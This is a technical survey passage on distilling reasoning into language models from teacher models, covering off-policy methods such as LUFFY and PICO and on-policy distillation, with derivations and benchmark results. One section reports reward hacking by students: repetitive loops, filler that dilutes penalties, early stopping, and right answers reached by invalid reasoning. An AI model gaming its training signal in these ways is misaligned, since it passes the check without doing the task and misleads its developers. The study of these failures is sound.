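*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced LUFFY, the best-known version for language models. Each group contains seven answers from the student and one correct answer, already verified by a checker, from the much stronger model DeepSeek-R1. If all seven student answers fail, the group's mean reward is 1/8 and the teacher's answer has an advantage of 7/8 (LUFFY omits the division by the standard deviation). That advantage shrinks as more student answers succeed, reaching zero when all seven do, so the teacher's influence on each prompt fades as the student learns to solve it.

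Yan and colleagues prove that if the importance weights are bounded, the update converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the policy may not be the best one. In practice, they replace the teacher's probability in the weight with 1 and drop the clipping, because DeepSeek-R1 tokenizes text differently from the student and ready-made datasets don't include probabilities. *MOER* (2026) still describes this substitution as standard practice.

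The substitution changes the objective. Without a baseline, the average over teacher answers becomes Σ T(y) π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y), which is the policy gradient for a reward of T(y) r(y). In the running example, that product is 0.10 for A and 0.48 for B, so the teacher term alone would train the student to always answer B. LUFFY avoids this outcome by using only correct teacher answers, but among several correct solutions, the term still favours the one the teacher writes most often.

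The substitution also makes the update for each teacher token proportional to the student's own probability for it, so training has little effect on the unfamiliar tokens that the student most needs to learn. Yan and colleagues observed that the student's outputs quickly lost variety and that its early lead over ordinary reward training disappeared. They therefore pass the weight through the function f(π) = π/(π + 0.1). This makes the update for a token with probability 0.01 about eight times as large, nearly equal to that for a token with probability 0.9. *ExGRPO* (2025) uses a function of the same form to replay a model's own earlier answers, which reduces noise but adds a small bias.

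Keeping the clipping also has a drawback. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, reports that clipping suppresses updates on the tokens that matter most to the teacher's reasoning. This happens easily if the ratio compares the student's current probability for a token with its earlier one. With a limit of 1.2, a token whose probability starts at 0.001 stops contributing to the update once that probability reaches 0.0012.

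Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 45,000 problems with DeepSeek-R1 solutions and compared LUFFY with other uses of the same data. The scores are average percentages.

| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| Imitation only | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| Imitation, then reward | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Outside mathematics, both methods with a separate imitation stage scored about ten points or more below reward training alone. LUFFY scored only half a point above reward training alone, so the benefit of the teacher was largely confined to mathematics. The clearest case for including teacher answers comes from Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model whose reward on a set of hard problems fell to zero under ordinary reward training but rose steadily with LUFFY.

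### Sampling between the teacher and the student

The weights become extreme because the teacher's and student's probabilities differ so much, so some methods generate rollouts from a mixture of the two models. Zhang, Hans and colleagues (2026) average the two models' logits at every token, use importance weights to correct for the difference between the mixture and the student, and reduce the teacher's share as training proceeds. In the running example, an equal blend gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.04, 0.62 and 0.34. A appears four times as often as under the student alone, and the weights range from 0.25 to 2.1, compared with 0.1 to 7 under the teacher alone.

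*When All Rollouts Fail* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter blend called PICO. At each step, the student and a teacher that has seen a solution both list their most probable next tokens. PICO keeps only the tokens that appear on both lists and samples among them in proportion to the student's probabilities. If the student gives the kept tokens a total probability of Z, each becomes 1/Z times as likely as it was under the student, so the importance ratio is known exactly. The teacher's list grows until Z passes a minimum, which limits how far any step can differ from the student's distribution. If the list reaches its maximum length first, the student chooses the token without the teacher.

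PICO generates a blended answer only when a whole group of eight has failed, and adds it to the group only if it is correct. This added a correct answer to up to 80% of such groups. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems. Its average score on four benchmarks was 32.7% with GRPO and 37.2% with PICO. PICO's score fell to 33.8% when the teacher's own answers replaced the blended ones, and to 35.3% without the importance ratio, so staying close to the student mattered more than the ratio. Even with the ratio, the update isn't exact, because the ratio accounts for the blending but not for the rule that blended answers are added only when they are correct and the whole group has failed.

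The weights are unnecessary if the student is never trained to produce the teacher's tokens. In PrefixRL, the student receives the first part of a correct solution and learns to complete it by ordinary reward training, while also training on the original problems. Setlur and colleagues, who propose the method, prove that the best policy for this mixture is also the best for the original problems alone, provided the solutions are correct and the student could represent a policy that writes them.

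They tested this on 1,000 problems that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for reasoning had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Most solutions came from sampling the same model many more times, but solutions by Qwen3-4B worked about as well. On the 2025 AIME, pass@1 rose from 38.2% to 61.3%. In separate tests, training the student only on problems with part of the solution supplied still raised its success on the original problems. A student with separate parameters for every prefix could not have improved in this way, because training would never have updated the parameters for the beginnings of its answers.

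## Scoring the student's own outputs with the teacher: on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token, so training covers the student's own mistakes, as in DAgger. Two papers from June 2023 brought this idea to large language models. Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), by Agarwal and colleagues, compares the teacher's and student's next-token distributions at each prefix. *MiniLLM*, by Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), minimises the reverse KL between the two models' distributions over complete answers, so the training signal for each token also depends on the tokens that come after it.

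### One training step

First the student samples answers to a batch of prompts. The teacher then computes the probability it would have given each token at that point in the answer. Because the answer is already written, the teacher can score all of it in a single pass, which is much faster than generating one. The update then makes the student more likely to write the tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did, and less likely to write the others.

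In the most common version, the loss is the reverse KL at each prefix, summed over the answer:

L = E[ Σₜ KL(π(· | sₜ)‖T(· | sₜ)) ], with each prefix sₜ drawn from the student

Most implementations estimate this from the sampled tokens alone. Write dₜ = log [T(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ)] for the teacher log-ratio of token t. The parameters then move in the direction

Σₜ dₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)

which is the policy gradient update with the log-ratio in place of the advantage. Suppose the student is solving x² = 9, has written "x =", and now samples "3", to which it gave a probability of 0.6. If the teacher gives "3" a probability of 0.3, the log-ratio is log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69, and the update makes "3" less likely. If the teacher had given it 0.9, the log-ratio would have been +0.41 and "3" would have become more likely.

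The code has to treat dₜ as a fixed number. Differentiating the log-ratio would give −∇log π(aₜ | sₜ), which doesn't involve the teacher and averages to zero over the student's samples. *OC-OPD* (2026) points out that with dₜ fixed, the average update over all possible next tokens follows the gradient of the reverse KL at that prefix.

GKD covers a wider family of losses:

L = (1 − λ) E[ D(T‖π) on answers from a dataset ] + λ E[ D(T‖π) on the student's answers ]

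Here D is a divergence averaged over the tokens of an answer. It can be forward KL, reverse KL, or a form of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which lies between the two and stays finite even if the distributions don't overlap. Agarwal and colleagues trained students of 77 to 800 million parameters with a teacher of about 3 billion. Training on the student's own answers improved the starting models 2.1 times as much as standard distillation did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic. The best divergence depended on the task, and moving from forward toward reverse KL made the outputs less varied.

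### One token, a shortlist or the whole vocabulary

A single sampled token shows whether the student wrote that token too often, but not what it should have written instead. Suppose only three tokens can follow "x =" in the example. The last four columns of this table show how much a reverse KL update with a step size of 1 changes each token's logit.

| Next token | Student | Teacher | Sampled token ("3") | Full vocabulary | Student's top 2 | Teacher's top 2 |
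|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.277 | −0.190 | −0.064 | −0.282 |
| − | 0.3 | 0.2 | +0.208 | −0.009 | +0.064 | 0 |
| ± | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.069 | +0.199 | 0 | +0.282 |

The teacher gives "±" the highest probability, since both 3 and −3 are solutions. But the sampled-token update raises "−" three times as much as "±", because it raises the other tokens in proportion to the student's current probabilities. Most updates therefore move probability to the wrong token until the student draws "±", which happens one time in ten. The log-ratio of 1.61 then raises the probability of "±" by a large amount, so the error averages out over many samples.

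The full-vocabulary version removes this noise by summing over every possible next token, but it needs the teacher's probability for each of them at every position. A top-k version keeps only k tokens and rescales both models' probabilities to sum to 1 over that shortlist. *AsyncOPD* (2026) describes the choice as a trade-off between computation, vocabulary coverage and noise. Coverage also depends on which model picks the shortlist. The teacher's top two tokens include "±", which the student most needs to learn, but the student's top two do not. A longer shortlist makes such omissions rarer, but one picked by the student will still tend to omit tokens the student rarely writes. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) describes a shortlist picked by the student, and *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes one picked by the teacher.

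Fu and colleagues tested their version on a 7-billion-parameter student that averaged 28.2% on five mathematics benchmarks, with a teacher that averaged 56.0%. Sampled-token training raised the student's average to 36.4%, and using the teacher's shortlist raised it to 41.7%. Most of that difference arose because the two models split some text, such as the marker that opens the reasoning, into different tokens, so the teacher gave a low probability to text it would have tokenized differently. Ignoring the affected tokens raised the sampled-token score to 40.7%. When training alternated between mathematics and a household-task simulation, however, ignoring them raised the mathematics score only from 34.8% to 36.6%, while the shortlist again reached 41.7%.

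Other estimators reduce the noise without dropping tokens. Song and Zheng describe vOPD, which subtracts the average log-ratio at the prefix as a baseline. In the example, that average is −0.38, so the weight on "3" shrinks from −0.69 to −0.32 without changing the average update. TT-OPD sums exactly over the student's top tokens and adds a correction whenever the sampled token is not among them.

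None of these estimators fully solves the problem of rare answers. In the running example, the average push on answer A is 0.033 under reverse KL, compared with 0.008 under exact policy gradient and 0.09 under forward KL. The reverse-KL push is still proportional to the student's probability of writing A, apart from a logarithmic factor. Full-vocabulary scoring can raise the probability of a rare next token that the student didn't sample, but the teacher can't score the text that would follow that token until the student has written it.

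### Credit for later disagreement

The update so far is local: it treats each prefix as given and improves only the choice of the next token there. But an early token also determines which prefixes come later. Gu and colleagues derived the update that takes this into account by differentiating the reverse KL between complete answers. The two directions of movement are:

Local: E[ Σₜ dₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

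Sequence-level: E[ Σₜ (dₜ + dₜ₊₁ + … + dₙ) ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

In the sequence-level update, each token's weight includes the log-ratios of all the tokens after it. Earlier log-ratios drop out because the token can't affect them, so their contribution averages to zero. *GR-OPD* (2026) separates the sequence-level gradient into the local gradient and a second term, which makes a token less likely if large disagreements tend to follow it.

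Suppose a teacher solves half of its geometry problems with algebra and half with a diagram, and the student already chooses each method equally often. The student can copy the algebraic solutions exactly, but its best diagram solutions still differ from the teacher's by a KL of 1. The local update leaves the choice at 50%, because the two models already agree on it. The sequence-level update lowers the share of diagram solutions to 27%. Using diagrams less often reduces later disagreement with the teacher but increases disagreement over the choice of method, and 27% minimizes the sum. The two-step problem of Agrawal and colleagues depends on the same effect.

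A student that could learn both kinds of solution would end at 50% under either update. The sequence-level update therefore matters most for students that can't copy their teachers. It also rewards only agreement with the teacher, so it would steer this student away from diagrams even if its diagram solutions were correct more often.

Gu and colleagues needed three modifications to make sequence-level training work. Log-ratios are negative on average, so longer answers tend to have lower totals, and the student learned to return empty responses. Dividing the sum of later log-ratios by the number of remaining tokens corrected this. Small students also learned to produce repetitive text that the teacher scored highly, so Gu and colleagues sampled each token from a mixture of 20% teacher and 80% student. Finally, they computed the immediate term by summing over the whole vocabulary, so only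 the later terms had to be estimated from samples.

Gu and colleagues corrected for the mixture with a single importance ratio per token instead of the exact product, so their update only approximates the sequence-level gradient. The method still outperformed standard distillation on five sets of instructions, with students ranging from 120 million to 7 billion parameters.

Most later work uses the local update because it is less noisy. Fu and colleagues bound the worst-case variance of both updates, assuming that the log-ratios and the gradients of the log-probabilities are bounded. For an answer of n tokens, the local update adds n terms of limited size, so its magnitude grows at most like n and its variance at most like n². Each term in the sequence-level update contains up to n log-ratios, so the update's magnitude can grow like n² and its variance like n⁴. Doubling the length of an answer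 therefore multiplies the first variance bound by 4 and the second by 16. Real variance may grow more slowly, but in a small synthetic task Fu and colleagues also found that counting more future log-ratios in each term made the gradients noisier and training less stable.

A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 gives intermediate versions, in which token t has the weight

dₜ + γ dₜ₊₁ + γ² dₜ₊₂ + …

The update is local when γ is 0 and sequence-level when γ is 1. With γ = 0.9, a token's weight mostly reflects the next ten tokens or so. Song and Zheng describe γOPD, a September 2026 method by Liu and colleagues that uses this formula. For any fixed γ below 1, the bound on the weight's variance no longer grows with the answer's length, though this doesn't bound the variance of the whole gradient.

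When Liu and colleagues trained without a task reward, an intermediate discount factor γ worked better than γ = 1, which produced much larger gradients and quickly made the student's outputs less varied. But Thinking Machines found no benefit from any γ above 0. These results don't show which discount is best in general, and a value that works for short answers may be too noisy for long ones.

### A policy gradient without a task reward

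Thinking Machines built on-policy distillation by modifying an existing reinforcement learning script. The script already sampled answers and computed the student's log-probabilities, so they only had to set the advantage to the teacher log-ratio. The update doesn't optimise the task reward, because the modified script never checks whether an answer is right.

In one of the post's examples, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and missed that the ice would melt. The teacher, which solves the problem correctly, penalised the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning but not the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the text before it. A correct answer can also receive negative weights if it uses an approach that the teacher rarely takes.

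Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An RL View of OPD*, show exactly how distillation relates to reinforcement learning. For any fixed reference policy ρ that can produce the same answers,

−KL(π‖T) = E[ log (T/ρ) ] − KL(π‖ρ), with the average over the student's answers

The right-hand side is the usual reinforcement learning objective with a penalty for moving away from a reference model ρ. The reward is the log-probability under the teacher T minus the log-probability under the reference. The best policy is proportional to ρ × exp(reward), which here is ρ × T/ρ = T. The reference cancels, so a student with enough capacity ends up matching the teacher whichever reference is used.

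In the running example, A and B both start with positive log-ratios, so training at first favours both. Once the student's probabilities match the teacher's, all three log-ratios are zero and learning stops, at an expected reward of 0.58. The local update ends at the same point if the student can copy the teacher, although it is not generally the gradient of any loss function.

The cancellation requires the reward and the penalty to have equal weight, and *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) introduces a scaling factor that changes this balance. Doubling the reward changes the target from T to a policy proportional to ρ × (T/ρ)². With the untrained student as the reference ρ, that policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.31, 0.69 and 0.004. Its average reward is 0.72, which is higher than the teacher's because the teacher gives A ten times the student's probability and B less than three times.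 If B had the larger ratio, the same scaling would favour B. The method exaggerates whatever distinguishes the teacher from the reference, and Song and Zheng note that too much scaling has lowered accuracy and lengthened responses.

### Cost and accuracy against reward training

The best-known evidence for on-policy distillation comes from Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The Qwen team trained its smaller models in two phases. In the first, the models learned to imitate answers written by larger models. In the second, they wrote their own answers and were trained to align their logits with those of Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the team also tried reinforcement learning as the second phase. The scores are percentages on the 2024 AIME and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

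| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0 | 55.6 | not reported |
| Then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 61.3 | 17,920 |
| Then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 63.3 | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation reached a higher score in about a tenth of the time, but it needed an existing strong teacher. Qwen3-32B scores 81.4% on the same AIME problems and the larger teacher scores 85.7%, so the student had considerable room to improve before reaching either. The comparison doesn't test what happens once a student has caught up with its teacher.

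Thinking Machines repeated the experiment in October 2025 with Qwen3-8B-Base. Fine-tuning on 400,000 prompts with answers from a larger model brought it to 60% on the 2024 AIME, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised it to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% through further fine-tuning would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, depending on whether the computation used to generate the teacher's answers is included. It extrapolated the fine-tuning curve to two million prompts to get this estimate and didn't run that experiment. It took its figure for reinforcement learning from the Qwen report.

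The saving was even larger in a separate experiment, at 50 to 100 times. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used it as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same starting model. The copy reached the teacher's score in fewer than 10 steps. But the teacher came from the reinforcement learning run, so the saving applies only to copying a good policy that someone has already found. The post makes a similar point, that reinforcement learning spends most of its computation on search.

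Sometimes a developer only wants the student to match the teacher, as when restoring behaviour that a model lost during fine-tuning. Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data, which lowered its score on an instruction-following test from 85% to 79%. Distillation from the original Qwen3-8B then raised that score to 83%, and the model's score on questions about the documents also rose, from 36% to 41%.

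### Whose rollouts, and which KL?

Comparisons between on-policy and off-policy distillation often change both the source of the rollouts and the KL. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, varied the two independently. They trained 1-billion-parameter Llama students with 8-billion-parameter teachers on medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning, using the full vocabulary, two learning rates and three random seeds per setting.

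The source of the rollouts made little difference to accuracy on these tasks. The best settings averaged 72% with the student's rollouts and 73% with the teacher's. Accuracy with forward KL was between 71% and 73% regardless of rollout source or learning rate, while accuracy with reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%. On-policy training also didn't reduce forgetting. Scores on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11 to 14 points at the higher one.

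Reverse KL is more fragile because of its gradients. Under forward KL, the gradient on each token's logit is a difference of two probabilities, so it lies between −1 and 1. Under reverse KL, the gradient contains a log-ratio and can become very large if the student often writes a token to which the teacher assigns almost no probability. It also nearly vanishes for tokens that the student hardly ever writes, even if the teacher gives them high probability. Reverse KL therefore depends more on which prefixes appear in training, and at the lower learning rate it worked much better on the student's own rollouts.

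Student rollouts did help with harder problems. Piskorz and colleagues trained models to combine three numbers into a target value and tested them on problems with four. Models trained on student-favoured rollouts scored about 10 to 15 percentage points higher than those trained on teacher-favoured ones, whether the loss was forward or reverse KL. On the original three-number task, forward KL gave a higher pass@10 than reverse KL at a similar pass@1.

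The short answers in the main experiments limit how far these results apply. The teachers' responses averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which gives errors little chance to compound, and on-policy training is meant to prevent compounding errors. In a test on competition mathematics, where responses averaged 622 tokens, reverse KL on student rollouts gave the highest accuracy at the lower learning rate. This is weak evidence because each setting was run only once, but it is consistent with the theory that student rollouts matter more for long answers.

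### Reusing old rollouts

In strictly on-policy training, the student generates new answers and the teacher scores them at every step. *Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) avoids most of this work by sampling answers from the starting student once, storing the teacher's log-probabilities for them, and training on this fixed set. An 8-billion-parameter student trained this way reached 69.9% on the 2024 AIME in 30 GPU hours, while standard on-policy distillation took 120 GPU hours to reach similar accuracy.

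Wu and colleagues prove that if the student can represent the teacher, both updates are zero when the two models agree. They also show that the updates are identical at first and that the bound on their difference grows as the student moves away from its starting point. The method works well in their experiments partly because the student stays close to that point. If the student moves further, the method loses some of the advantage of on-policy training, because the stored answers don't contain the new prefixes the student reaches.

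On stored tokens, the update dₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) is also a gradient descent step on ½dₜ², half the squared log-ratio. Li and colleagues minimise this squared loss directly, softened to limit the effect of extreme log-ratios, and add a bonus for varied outputs. The bonus slightly shifts the optimum toward a policy more varied than the teacher. Training repeatedly on saved rollouts let the student reach its final performance after about 10 batches of new answers, instead of more than 40 with one update per batch.

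Old samples introduce two kinds of error. The student's stored answers can become outdated, which *f-OPD* (Chen, Zhang and Wu, 2026) calls rollout drift, and so can the context behind the teacher's scores, which it calls supervision drift. Reusing a batch requires importance weights, clipping or a limit on how far the policy moves (*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, 2026). Full-vocabulary scores avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on which next token the old student sampled, but the stored prefixes still come from the old student.

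Wu and colleagues add the condition that the same model should write the answers for the initial fine-tuning and serve as the teacher during distillation. They report that using different models lowers performance with both stored and new rollouts, but more with stored ones. The mismatch can't change the endpoint for a student that can copy its teacher and sees enough varied prefixes, because the log-ratios are then zero only when the student matches the teacher. It can still matter for real students, which have limited capacity and stop training long before that.

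## When the teacher's scores mislead the student

On-policy distillation usually runs without a checker, so it reinforces any answer the teacher scores highly, whether or not the answer is good. A strong teacher's scores are usually fairly reliable on text like the teacher's own, but the student's text can be very different, particularly early in training.

### The teacher's log-probability as a reward

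Splitting the log-ratio in the reverse KL at a prefix s into its two parts gives

−KL(π‖T) = E[ log T(a | s) ] + H(π), with a drawn from the student

where H(π) is the student's entropy. This is the reinforcement learning form of distillation described earlier, with a uniform reference policy. The reward for a token is the teacher's log-probability, and the entropy term adds a bonus for keeping the choice of token varied. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, call the teacher an implicit reward model for this reason.

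In the running example, this reward is −2.30 for A, −0.22 for B and −2.30 for C, so a program that passes every test scores the same as one that passes none. Long answers add another problem, because the student can reach prefixes that the teacher would almost never write. For example, once the student has written the same line five times, the teacher may assign a probability near 1 to the line repeating, even though it would never start such a loop itself. Each repeated token then gets a log-probability close to zero, which is the maximum. Training that exploits such a flaw is called reward hacking.

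### A successful run and a collapsed one

Cui and colleagues compared two pairs of models, training each for 100 rounds of sampling on mathematics problems. In the first pair, the student was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B, which is the same model after reinforcement learning. In the second, the student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which had no post-training, and the teacher was Qwen3-4B. The table gives results on the AIME problems of 2024 to 2026, with a length limit of 16,384 tokens for the first pair and 8,192 for the second.

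| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens | Cut off at the limit | Severely repetitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Its student, after | 37.1% | 9,720 | 16.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Its student, before | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Its student, after | 5.4% | 8,160 | 99.4% | 38.0% |

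The second student learned a behavior that its teacher almost never shows. This problem was not visible in the training curves, because the loss converged as smoothly as in the successful run and accuracy even rose a little.

The flaw was present in the teacher's scores before training. Cui and colleagues sampled answers from each untrained student and sorted them into ten equal groups by the teacher's average log-ratio. With JustRL-1.5B, the higher-scoring groups contained shorter answers and more correct ones. With Qwen3-4B, they contained longer and more repetitive answers, almost none of them correct. Training made these initially rare answers common.

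Cui and colleagues repeated the second run but excluded answers that hit the length limit from the loss. The student began to degenerate as before and then recovered, although only about a tenth of its answers still contributed to training. Its accuracy averaged 13.2% on AIME and AMC, another mathematics competition, compared with 10.2% without the change. The gains with two larger teachers were 0.5 and 2.6 points. Fine-tuning the student on teacher-written answers beforehand prevented the collapse and led to 16.4% accuracy, though that student also started from a higher level.

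### Why answers run on or stop short

Part of the problem can come from averaging the loss over the tokens of each answer, as many implementations do, including the one Cui and colleagues used. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation*, point out that a student can then shrink the penalty for a bad answer by adding filler. If 200 tokens of faulty reasoning have an average log-ratio of −0.5, adding 1,800 filler tokens with a log-ratio of zero brings the average to −0.05, and each faulty token gets a tenth of the original penalty.

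The opposite exploit also occurs, in which a student writes a safe opening sentence to which the teacher assigns high probability and stops before the difficult part. In both cases, Wang and colleagues saw the average log-ratio improve while accuracy fell. Clipping individual log-ratios or compressing large ones prevented both exploits in their experiments.

*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) identifies a different cause in students that reason at length before answering. The experiments distilled Qwen3-8B into students of 4, 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters. The students finished their reasoning within the length limit in 45% to 62% of training answers during the first five steps, but in 11% to 21% during the next five.

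Where a student had ended its reasoning, the teacher usually gave stopping a high probability too, with medians of 98%, 76% and 67% from the largest student to the smallest. In a typical answer that ran to the length limit, the teacher never gave stopping a probability above about one in ten million. Training could therefore preserve the stops a student already made but couldn't add new ones, and it mostly preserved those that followed a correct answer. About half of the largest student's stops followed a correct answer, but only 4% of the smallest student's did, and the smallest student ended up almost unable to finish. The teacher's scores correctly discouraged stopping after a wrong answer, but a student that learns only this keeps writing until it reaches the limit.

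### Which teachers suit which students

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) proposes that on-policy distillation succeeds only if the teacher and student have compatible thinking patterns and the teacher has some capability that the student hasn't already encountered in training.

Compatibility can be measured by how many tokens appear in both models' lists of likely next tokens. One experiment used this measure to compare two 4-billion-parameter teachers of broadly similar accuracy, each training Qwen3-1.7B-Base. One teacher was a base model whose only post-training was GRPO, and the other was the standard post-trained Qwen3-4B. The GRPO teacher had more overlap with the student at the start and produced a more accurate student. The difference in overlap later disappeared, but the difference in the students' accuracy remained.

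The evidence for the second condition comes from experiments with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student. With JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between their scores. It learned nothing useful from the 7-billion-parameter model of its own family, even though that model scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. In a separate comparison, the 7-billion-parameter model was a much better teacher after further reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues conclude that the original version had learned from the same data as the student and had little to add. This is plausible, but they have no independent measure of new capability, so the condition is hard to check before training.

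They also ran the experiment in reverse, with JustRL-1.5B as the student. When the teacher was the same model before reinforcement learning, the student lost almost exactly the accuracy it had gained from reinforcement learning, as expected from an objective that trains it to match the teacher. Surprisingly, the 7-billion-parameter teacher lowered the student's accuracy to the same level, even though this teacher scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. A complete copy of that teacher would not have lost accuracy, so the loss must have come from incomplete imitation.

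The failed teacher's average log-ratio still ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 75% of the time, compared with 73% for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that its pushes on individual tokens partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this. Wang and colleagues' strongest teacher, Qwen3-4B with additional GRPO training, gave correct answers lower average log-ratios than incorrect ones, and its student stayed near 2% on the 2025 AIME. Scoring a batch of student answers before training can therefore identify some bad teachers, but a teacher that ranks the answers well can still fail.

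Even a suitable teacher becomes less useful late in a long answer. Li and colleagues took student answers of more than 16,000 tokens and had the teacher take over at different points. The teacher's continuation was 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but only 2 points more accurate after 16,000. Some decline is inevitable because a late takeover leaves less to change, but long answers also made training worse. Limiting answers to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens during training produced the best students, while runs with limits of 10,000 and 15,000 became unstable. In the 15,000-token run, the student's predictions became erratic first at the ends of its answers, then closer to the beginnings.

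### How a better teacher can lower the reward

Agrawal and colleagues proved that a training step toward a better teacher can make the student worse, even when the gradients are exact and the student could copy the teacher perfectly. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers and the first two are correct.

| Answer | Reward | Student | Teacher | Log-ratio | Change in probability per unit step |
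|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0.49 | 0.05 | −2.28 | −0.535 |
| Second | 1 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 4.01 | +0.052 |
| Third | 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.22 | +0.483 |

The teacher is right 60% of the time and the student 50%. Suppose the student has a separate logit for each answer and takes a small natural-gradient step on the reverse KL, which means adding a multiple η of each answer's log-ratio to its logit. To first order, the probability of answer a changes by

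η π(a) [d(a) − d̄]

where d(a) is the log-ratio of a, and d̄ is its average under the student, here −1.19. The expected reward therefore changes at a rate of −0.535 + 0.052, or about −0.48 per unit step.

The loss happens because the teacher rarely gives the first answer, so the update sharply lowers its probability. Most of the probability removed goes to the wrong answer, whose log-ratio is negative but still above average. The second answer has by far the highest log-ratio, but the student gives it so rarely that it gains little at first.

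Agrawal and colleagues show that, in general, the rate is the covariance, over the student's answers, between the reward and the log-ratio. The teacher's expected reward doesn't appear in this formula. Their example uses different numbers and gives a rate of about −0.19, and *CoCA* (2026) contains a similar proof. Agrawal and colleagues' other counterexample is the two-step problem described earlier. Song and Zheng note that both results rule out a guarantee of improvement but don't imply that distillation usually does harm.

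The loss in this example is temporary if training continues. Repeated small steps take the student through policies proportional to π^(1−α) T^α, where π is the starting student and α rises from 0 to 1. The expected reward along the way is as follows:

| α | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The student's reward returns to its original level only after the student has covered almost nine-tenths of the path. A student that stops training before that point, or lacks the capacity to reach it, ends with a lower reward than it started with.

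Forward KL does better here because its natural-gradient step moves every probability in a straight line toward the teacher's, so the expected reward rises at a rate of 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the reward rises whenever the teacher's expected reward is higher than the student's, provided the prefixes are fixed and the student is flexible enough. But the usual optimizers for language models don't take natural-gradient steps. With ordinary gradients on the three logits, the reward initially falls under both losses, at a rate of 0.08 for forward KL and 0.25 for reverse KL.

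When answers take several steps, copying the teacher can lower the student's success rate whichever KL divergence is used. *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) gives an example with two routes to a solution. The teacher takes the first route 80% of the time and succeeds on 94% of attempts overall. The student takes the first route only 20% of the time, because it succeeds on 10% of attempts by that route and 80% by the second. Its overall success rate is 66%. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route before it learns to complete the first one, its success rate drops to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 24%.

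According to the analysis in *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026), the value of such a partial step depends on how well the teacher's choices turn out when the student has to finish the answer. This may be what happened to JustRL-1.5B under its 7-billion-parameter teacher, but nobody has tested that explanation. A task reward can detect some of these cases, and *Reward-Gated On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses one to keep the student from unlearning correct answers to which the teacher assigns low probability.

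### Does distillation add new abilities?

Reward training raises pass@1 more reliably than pass@k, and several studies find the same pattern for on-policy distillation. Cui and colleagues drew 256 answers to each of 90 AIME problems from the student in their successful pair, before and after training. They did the same with a second teacher, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview. Among the problems the student could solve before training, training raised the success rate on 91% with the first teacher and 84% with the second. By pass@256, however, the trained students no longer outperformed the starting student.

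A few problems still appeared to be solvable only after training. For each one, Cui and colleagues drew another 768 answers from the starting student and checked the relevant solutions by hand. They found that the starting student had solved all but one, and that the trained student had used invalid reasoning to reach the right number on the last, so no newly solved problems remained.

The audit deliberately gave extra attempts only to the starting student, so that student's total of 73 solved problems is not comparable with the trained students' totals of 65 and 63. The choice of teachers matters more, because both were produced by reinforcement learning on the same model that served as the student. If that training had mostly made existing solutions more frequent, neither teacher had much new ability to pass on.

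Wang and colleagues avoided this objection by using teachers of up to 32 billion parameters with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, and still found that the untrained student caught up by pass@1024. But AIME answers are whole numbers below 1,000, so some successes in 1,024 attempts may be lucky guesses. In *Solving Without Stopping*, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 or 48 attempts also changed little for most students. The clearest exception was the 4-billion-parameter student in its reasoning mode, which solved 70% of the 2026 AIME problems at least once in 48 attempts, up from 40%.

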